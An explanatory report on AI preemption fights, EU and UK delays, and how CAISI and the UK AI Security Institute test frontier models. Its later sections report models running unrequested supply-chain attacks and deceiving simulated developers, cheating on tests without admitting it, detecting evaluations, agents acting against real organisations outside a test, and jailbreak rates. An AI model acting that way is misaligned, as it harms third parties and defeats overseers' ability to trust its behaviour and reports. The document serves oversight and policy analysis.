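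| Source of the gain | Calculation | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper federal contracts | $1.3 trillion of professional services × 3% higher productivity | $39 billion |
| Higher tax receipts | Extra GDP, rising from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035 × 17.3% collected in tax | $561 billion |

Wagener got the 3% in the first row by multiplying a finding by an assumption. His group had found that workers using AI were 15% more productive on average. He assumed, without giving evidence, that uniform national rules would raise the use of AI among contractors by 20%, and 20% of 15% is 3%.

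The second row, which supplies 94% of the total, has a much bigger problem: it treats the entire benefit of AI as a benefit of preemption. The extra GDP comes from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimated that generative AI would make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would be with no AI at all. Wagener labelled this gain "GDP With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs", as though AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if state laws remained. Yet Wagener himself writes only that state rules would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years.

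Arnon's forecast includes no estimate of the effect of state laws. He based the speed of adoption on earlier technologies, such as personal computers and cloud computing, and multiplied it by the long-run gain, so Wagener's tax calculation is easy to redo with his own 20% guess. If preemption raised adoption by 20% above Arnon's path, the extra tax would be 20% of $561 billion, or about $112 billion. Adding the $39 billion from contracts gives about $151 billion, a quarter of the published figure. With a guess of 5%, the total would be about $38 billion. Nobody has measured the right percentage, so the $600 billion figure is very weak evidence of what differing state laws cost.

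Arnon's group made a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. This is another reason to doubt the larger estimate for removing state AI laws. The two figures measure slightly different things, but it would be odd if removing those laws helped the budget more than AI itself did.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the figure much lower, at up to $269 billion, even though it started from a more optimistic forecast of AI's effect on growth. The estimate was lower because Wagener counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year, while in November he let the gains accumulate from year to year. In both versions, he attributed the whole gain from AI to preemption.

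Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a rival estimate, which calculates what would happen if Colorado's original law applied everywhere. This would measure the cost of strict rules but not the cost of rules that differ between states, because every state has the same law in the calculation, and an equally strict federal law would cost the same.

The complaint about differing laws is still partly right. At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed out that some online safety laws require a service to verify its users' ages while also limiting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that inconsistent rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave certain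 states. CCIA counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, and a small company selling hiring software in all 50 states has reason to worry about them.

This argument is weaker against state safety laws for frontier models. Those laws mostly apply to a handful of very large companies that can afford lawyers, and the states have copied a good deal from each other. OpenAI has tried to make use of these similarities. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, uses the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which enough states pass matching laws to create a national standard before Congress acts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

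### Why the states keep legislating

States reply that they are making rules because Congress has not. Fiefia made this argument at the December debate and called the states "laboratories of democracy", where they can try out rules that Congress could later adopt. Many state officials want Congress to take over some of this rulemaking. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

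The reply is a strong argument against the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended state laws without replacing them, though it doesn't show that any particular state law is good. It is weaker against a federal law with real safety duties, and the two sides are closer on such a law than the lawsuits suggest. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted one consistent national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also saw value in consistency, provided that Congress matched the strongest state protections. They disagree about how strict the national rule should be.

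Congress may take a while to pass an AI law. Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive one would pass. The incoming Democratic majorities make Congress less likely to broadly override state laws, and the party won six more governorships in November. Lau and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress.

### Delay in Europe and Britain

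The European Union already has a comprehensive law, the AI Act, so the argument there has been about when its rules should take effect. The Act places its heaviest duties for AI products on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems with sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and in August 2027 for systems that are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices.

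An amending law known as the omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, giving companies 16 and 12 extra months respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of the original deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. This is a fair reason, since companies can hardly prepare to meet unfinished standards, but the delay also rewards those who were slow.

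The high-risk duties require companies to test systems such as recruitment tools and medical devices for qualities like accuracy and robustness. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and are not changed by the new high-risk dates. The omnibus also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, while xAI was fighting a similar ban in Minnesota.

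Britain's delay matters more for frontier safety because it keeps postponing its rules for frontier developers. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies making the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for new laws, the new Labour government repeated the intention but didn't name a bill. In 2025 ministers delayed the legislation again, saying they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

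The UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Until such a law passes, ministers have no law written specifically to make developers act on the AI Security Institute's findings.

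## The government bodies that test models and how they get access

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have no legal right to see a model, so they work with whatever developers agree to hand over. The EU AI Office does have that right under the AI Act. Developers have mostly been willing, and much of the trouble in 2026 came from the White House. CAISI lost a director after four days, and officials asked two companies to keep their newest models from the British testers until American reviewers had finished.

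### CAISI

Axios traces CAISI to President Biden's executive order of 2023. The office outlived the order because the Commerce Department chose to keep it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it, but none had passed. A commerce secretary can therefore change the office's duties or close it, which only Congress could do if the office were established by law.

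Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The office can ask a developer for an unreleased model, a version with the safeguards off, and help with joint research, but it cannot require the developer to provide any of these.

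The office's budget is $10 million a year, about what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend every seven minutes in 2026. By August, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the office more money and support, according to the Associated Press. Companies rarely lobby to expand an agency that inspects them, but this one has no power to punish developers for the mistakes it finds.

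CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but he held it for only four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of CAISI (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November.

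Burns's removal may do more lasting harm than the vacancy. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. This creates a conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to give up the shares, which Burns did. If a past job at the wrong company rules candidates out even after they do this, the office has far fewer people to choose from, and the best of them have a good reason not to relocate for the job.

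### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute dates from November 2023 and describes itself as a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its legal basis is therefore about as weak as CAISI's, and ministers could probably reorganise it without a vote in Parliament.

The institute is more secure in practice because it has money and political support. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is well over its current annual budget.

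Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting top technical staff to government despite paying less than private companies, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. The institute's staff wrote Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent testers now use, including some in the United States.

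The institute has no powers of its own, but it can also influence policy through an interested prime minister, who can propose a law or raise concerns with other governments. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee.

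### How an access agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the American office in 2024, under President Biden. These were memoranda of understanding, which state what each side intends to do and are normally not binding. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

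The Trump administration renegotiated both agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not list the changes in its announcement, but it described the agreements as a way for the government to understand "the state of international AI competition", which sounds much more like the Action Plan than a safety institute.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, which also builds frontier models, was not on the list, so Tom's Hardware slightly exaggerated when it concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part.

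CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Early testing gives the developer time to fix problems, while later testing can catch problems that appear once people use the model or the developer updates it. In its announcement, NIST promises testing before release but sets no minimum number of days for it. This is a serious gap because a developer could hand over a model the weekend before launch and still say that the government had tested it.

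Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure the models' underlying abilities. The public version of a chatbot will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it may not reveal what the model could do if someone found a way around the refusal or stole the model and removed its safeguards. Testers also need the public version, to see how hard its safeguards are to break.

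The British institute also tests models with their safeguards disabled. On 1 December 2026 it published results for two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The word "frequently" suggests that CAISI doesn't always get access to models in this form, and it can't require that access under a voluntary agreement.

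The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which are secure computer systems open only to people with clearance. There, government testers can ask questions about weapons that would be unsafe to ask elsewhere, because some questions are themselves secret and reveal which steps experts consider difficult. Testers can't type such questions into a company's ordinary service, where the company might keep a record of them.

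CAISI gets help with testing from the TRAINS Taskforce (short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government that it convenes. Evaluators from other agencies can join a test, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This makes sense for a small office, since the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons is mostly in the Energy Department and much of its knowledge of hacking is in the National Security Agency. But the office also has to rely on agencies that put their own work first.

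CAISI's findings are meant to inform the government and lead to "voluntary product improvements". For example, if testers find that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, they can tell the developer, who decides whether to retrain the model, add a filter or release it unchanged. It is valuable for officials to know about the danger, but they couldn't use the agreement to act on it.

**Publication.** CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, including one of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has since stopped, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report could serve as instructions for an attacker and an unreleased model is a trade secret. But these are reasons to omit details rather than publish nothing, and the British institute publishes reports on American models.

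NIST said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total is respectable for an office of its size, but it combines tests done before and after release and doesn't show how long each test took or whether a developer changed anything because of it. Since CAISI is not a regulator and has stopped publishing, the number of developers who fixed something because of its tests would be a much better measure of its value.

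### Which country tests first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. In June, the same office had joined in asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

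The administration wanted to make sure that American models were secure before anyone shared them with partners such as Britain. The concern has some merit, because an unreleased model without its safeguards may be the most dangerous version of that model, and each additional organisation with access could leak it. But the institute had been testing American models for years, and Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners.

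Going second leaves the British less time to test. If a developer sets aside four weeks for outside testing and the American reviewers take three, the British have one week left. If the Americans use up all four, the British test the model after its launch or not at all. The United States also loses when British testing is cut short, because the British team is much better funded, checks the same models at British expense, and might notice what the Americans missed.

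Bloomberg reported that the White House had asked companies to stop sharing their models, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it had ordered them to. The difference probably mattered little to Anthropic. The US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so it had reason to take even a request seriously.

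It is also unclear when the interruption began. Bloomberg had already reported that Anthropic did not share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute and did not explain why. Butcher identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5.1 and blames the White House. Kelly counts the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model. If Anthropic was acting on its own the first time, then both a developer and Washington have limited the institute's access to models.

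The White House reversed its position in October, restoring UK access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Telegraph first reported the change on 11 October and said that AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for it privately. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan confirmed the news in a speech the next day and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had helped ministers talk to technology executives.

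Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption may have been longer, particularly for Mythos 5.1.

Britain regained access to new models after seventeen days, through lobbying and a well-timed royal occasion. The gap was not a disaster, but it is worrying that neither the lobbying nor the occasion would stop the White House from making the same request about the next model. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

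A British law could help if a developer were reluctant to give testers early access to a model, for example by making that access a condition of selling the model in Britain. It would help much less if the US government were opposed. If it forbade the developer to share the model, the developer would have to break one country's rules or leave the British market, and Britain could easily end up unable to test the model or use it.

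Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should prepare for this by doing more work that doesn't depend on early access. They suggest helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and researching ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Both seem worth doing, but neither would help ministers find out what a new model can do before its release.

The institute can also test open-weight models without permission, since anyone can download them. But in its own research, two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed only about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A tester with only open models would therefore learn about a new hacking ability roughly half a year after customers of the closed models got it.

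### How the two bodies compare

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; often gets models with reduced safeguards | Goodwill of the developers, which the White House can interrupt; has tested models with safeguards disabled |
| **Independence** | Part of the Commerce Department; its acting head also runs NIST; officials have asked staff to report informally to a White House office | Part of the science and technology department; relies on foreign companies for most of the models that matter |
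| **Publication** | Has stopped publishing its evaluations | Publishes technical reports and its warning to the prime minister |
| **Power to act** | Cannot block a release or order a change; informs agencies and suggests improvements to developers | Cannot block a release or order a change; informs ministers and suggests improvements to developers |

The two bodies lack the same powers, so differences in what they publish and how independent they are matter more. Critics of CAISI's informal reporting line told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could easily be true, since an office with a small budget and no law behind it needs political support, and whoever provides that support will want to see the results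 first.

The reporting line would be less of a problem if CAISI still published its findings. Outside researchers could compare even short, regular summaries with their own tests and with the British reports, and would notice if someone had softened a finding. Because CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the office is honest or compromised.

The British institute has a different incentive problem, because it needs OpenAI's goodwill to get the next model and so has a reason to go easy on the current one. Its December report does not seem lenient. The institute reported that both OpenAI models took control of its simulated company network in every completed run, and it described at length how the test was easier than a real attack. However, outsiders can't tell whether there were other reports it chose not to write.

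Private testing firms have the same difficulty. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluators, but the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to run their own evaluations and hire outsiders. Part of the answer is that government testers have access to classified knowledge and are harder to dismiss. A developer is legally free to stop giving models to CAISI, but it would have to explain the decision to a government that can also block its exports.

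## How a government test is run and what its result shows

Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can block a model, so their influence depends largely on whether people believe their results. Testers start with a threat, such as a criminal using AI to break into a company. They turn the threat into tasks, give a model tools and time to attempt them, repeat the attempts, and compare the outcome with what human experts can do. Their choices in doing this can greatly change the result.

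### From a threat to a task

To test whether an AI model could help hackers, testers first have to decide what the attacker wants and which parts of the attack the model must do by itself. AISI at first adapted public "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. They are easy to mark because the model either finds the text or doesn't. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles are simpler than real attacks and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for the model to attack.

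AISI still uses the puzzles, which it grades from tasks for a novice, such as a data analyst, to tasks that need deep knowledge of security. No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests one skill, and a real intruder has to carry out dozens of linked steps.

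### The 32-step attack

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, and take programs apart to see how they work.

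A language model only produces text, so the testers use software to connect it to a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The model proposes a command, the software runs it, and the model uses the output to propose the next one. This can continue until the model has used 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. That is far more than it can process at once, so the software condenses earlier work during the run.

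AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all the steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in the April 2026 test, completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete them all, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

The 20-hour figure is less certain than the other numbers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute set human baselines for its puzzles by timing experts on just over a third of them and asking experts to estimate the rest. Only six puzzles take a human eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. Mythos Preview finished the range three times, but the comparison with a human would change if the range actually took an expert 12 hours, or 30.

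AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the testers learned very little about whether it could attack the equipment.

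### Whether six in ten beats three in ten

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, about twice the earlier version's rate. Some of that increase may be chance, because ten runs is a small sample and a model's output is partly random, so the same model takes a different route on each run.

Suppose a model has a true success rate *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. A 95% interval leaves out the values of *p* that would make the observed result very surprising. With 3 successes in 10:

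- At p = 7%, three or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, so 7% is the lower end.
- At p = 65%, three or fewer would happen only about 2.5% of the time, so 65% is the upper end.

The same calculation for 6 in 10 gives 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap heavily, but overlap does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the versions directly.

The two versions together succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. If they were equally good, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 runs, which can happen in 167,960 ways. The split is five and four in 105,840 of those, and six and three or more lopsided in the other 62,120, or 37%. Two equally capable versions would therefore show a gap at least this large 37% of the time. Statisticians usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference real, so these results can't show that the newer version is better.

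AISI had other evidence that the newer version was better, since it also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Using The Last Ones alone, the testers would need about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Those runs need not be expensive. On a harder range that AISI used later in the year, the median run of one OpenAI model cost $168, so 42 runs at that price would total about $7,000.

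For most safety decisions, though, the gap between three and six matters much less than the gap between none and three. An attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30%, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, and even at 7% the chance is about even. (This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, which is a generous assumption outside a range with no defenders.)

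The average number of steps completed is useful because it counts partial progress. But the steps differ in difficulty, so a rise in the average from 16 to 22 might mean a model got past one hard obstacle and then several easy ones.

### The range that was supposed to last

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no route deliberately built in for the attacker to find. Its machines also ran security software. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company.

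GPT-6.2 Astra completed the task in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate, so a dozen runs can be enough to tell two models apart when the difference is this large.

The testers had misconfigured a router, a flaw that more runs would not have fixed. It let the model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Help Net Security also reports that AISI had switched off a Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The models still did impressive work, designing experiments and building their own tools, but the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended.

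Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. That view goes further than the range result, but Haigh also drew on his agency's knowledge of how badly many real networks are protected.

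### What a model does without being asked

In all these tests, testers told the model to attack. The incidents of summer 2026 raised the worry that a model might also attack targets nobody had told it to attack. On 28 September, AISI published a test for this behaviour, which it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release.

The model worked on a security task in a simulation while testers watched for supply-chain attacks on software outside the task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts a program that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. The smallest equal number of runs that fits both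 percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI ran that many, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as a yes. That reply was arguably ambiguous, but the model still occasionally carried out a complete attack when the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope.

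AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. The model may have noticed signs that its environment was simulated. It's hard to know how that would affect the result, because a model might attack more freely when it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better when it suspects a test. AISI concluded only that GPT-6 Astra could possibly attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. The 29.2% figure is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often a customer's copy would attack somebody.

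### Chemical and biological tests

Testers can let a model attack a fake network from beginning to end, but they can't let it make a pathogen, so they test parts of the work instead. They might ask the model to answer difficult questions, write a laboratory procedure, or work out why an experiment failed. They compare its answers with those of trained scientists.

AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done.

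Much of the difficulty in making a biological weapon lies in practical skill, so a person who could pass a written exam might still ruin every experiment. To measure properly how much a model helps, testers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't, while both groups do harmless work that needs the same skills. Such a study is slow, and new models may come out before it ends.

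AISI also tests whether controls on biological AI tools would work. In October 2026, it announced on its blog a study of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting who may download a tool gives less protection than it seems to. In a second study that month, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that users could undo it with further training.

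### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published four evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards. The American models went along with 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

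CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, has the clearest design. CAISI fixed the benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick ones that favored American models after seeing the results. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests to check that it was running the model properly. The scores below come from six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
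|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 did well on public benchmarks and much worse on those that CAISI or others had kept private. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or by accident when its questions end up in the training data. This is a strong reason for governments to keep their own private tests, though the private benchmarks also measured different skills, which could explain part of the gap.

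CAISI used a method from school examinations to combine the results. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier.

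Critics suspect that these evaluations serve American trade policy. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that an independent index shows a steady gap between the two countries while CAISI shows a widening one. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) introduces a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, with the blunter complaint that talk of security threats is a way to lobby the state to hold China back. That complaint is about the think tank, not CAISI, but the think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release.

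Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not help CAISI's case when he announced the first DeepSeek evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that ordinary evaluations may miss how these models differ in behaviour and security. The report's first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

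Even so, CAISI does not appear to have skewed its numbers. In 2025 it found a comparable American model 35% cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks, a result it would have had reason to omit if its purpose were to sell American AI. AISI, which has no such industry to protect, estimated that open models lag by four to seven months on hacking, only a little less than CAISI's estimate of eight months across all subjects. The bias is more likely to be in which evaluations CAISI publishes. The White House had told it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so readers learned that DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak but got no comparable report on an American company's next product.

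### What can distort a result

A weak result may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. For its puzzles, AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest puzzles. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens. Better software around the model, or a human helping it, could raise scores further, so these results are best read as the minimum the models can do.

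Cheating can inflate a score, because a model may appear to solve a hard task when it has exploited a mistake in the test. Every model that AISI checked for this had tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to read the record of each run as well as the final score. US AISI (2024), now called CAISI, included such a review in its joint test of OpenAI's o1 with the British institute.

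Models can also work out that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite measures to prevent this. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or a bad habit. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in a September update to its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautioning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

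Testers sometimes have too little time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it freely downloadable by 27 July. A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 took full control of the target in none of them, while the best models averaged 20. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The results are useful for a week's work, but the testers called them preliminary, and an assessment done within 72 hours would have to be even less thorough.

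A result can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the public version had tighter safeguards. This is reassuring about the current public version but doesn't cover the next update.

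Testers can report that a model finishes an attack 3 times in 10, but even if the test is perfect, somebody else has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. No government has published a score on The Last Ones above which a model must stay private, and the US government's threshold for cyber ability is classified. Companies set their own limits. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra met its "critical" threshold after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system. Another company could accept the same evidence and still call the danger moderate.

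### What testing has changed

Government testing has had its clearest effect on safeguards. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safety rules on almost any subject, and report what they find to the developer. Between two generations of models, the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, although every system AISI tested could still be bypassed. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributes part of the increase to work with companies, but developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons.

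AISI has also had to fix its own safeguards. A government that tests dangerous abilities must be able to contain them, and AISI had not fully done so. During a routine hacking test, which AISI says covered seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test environment. The institute disclosed the incident, traced an attempted supply-chain attack to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and described changes to the security of its test environment in October.

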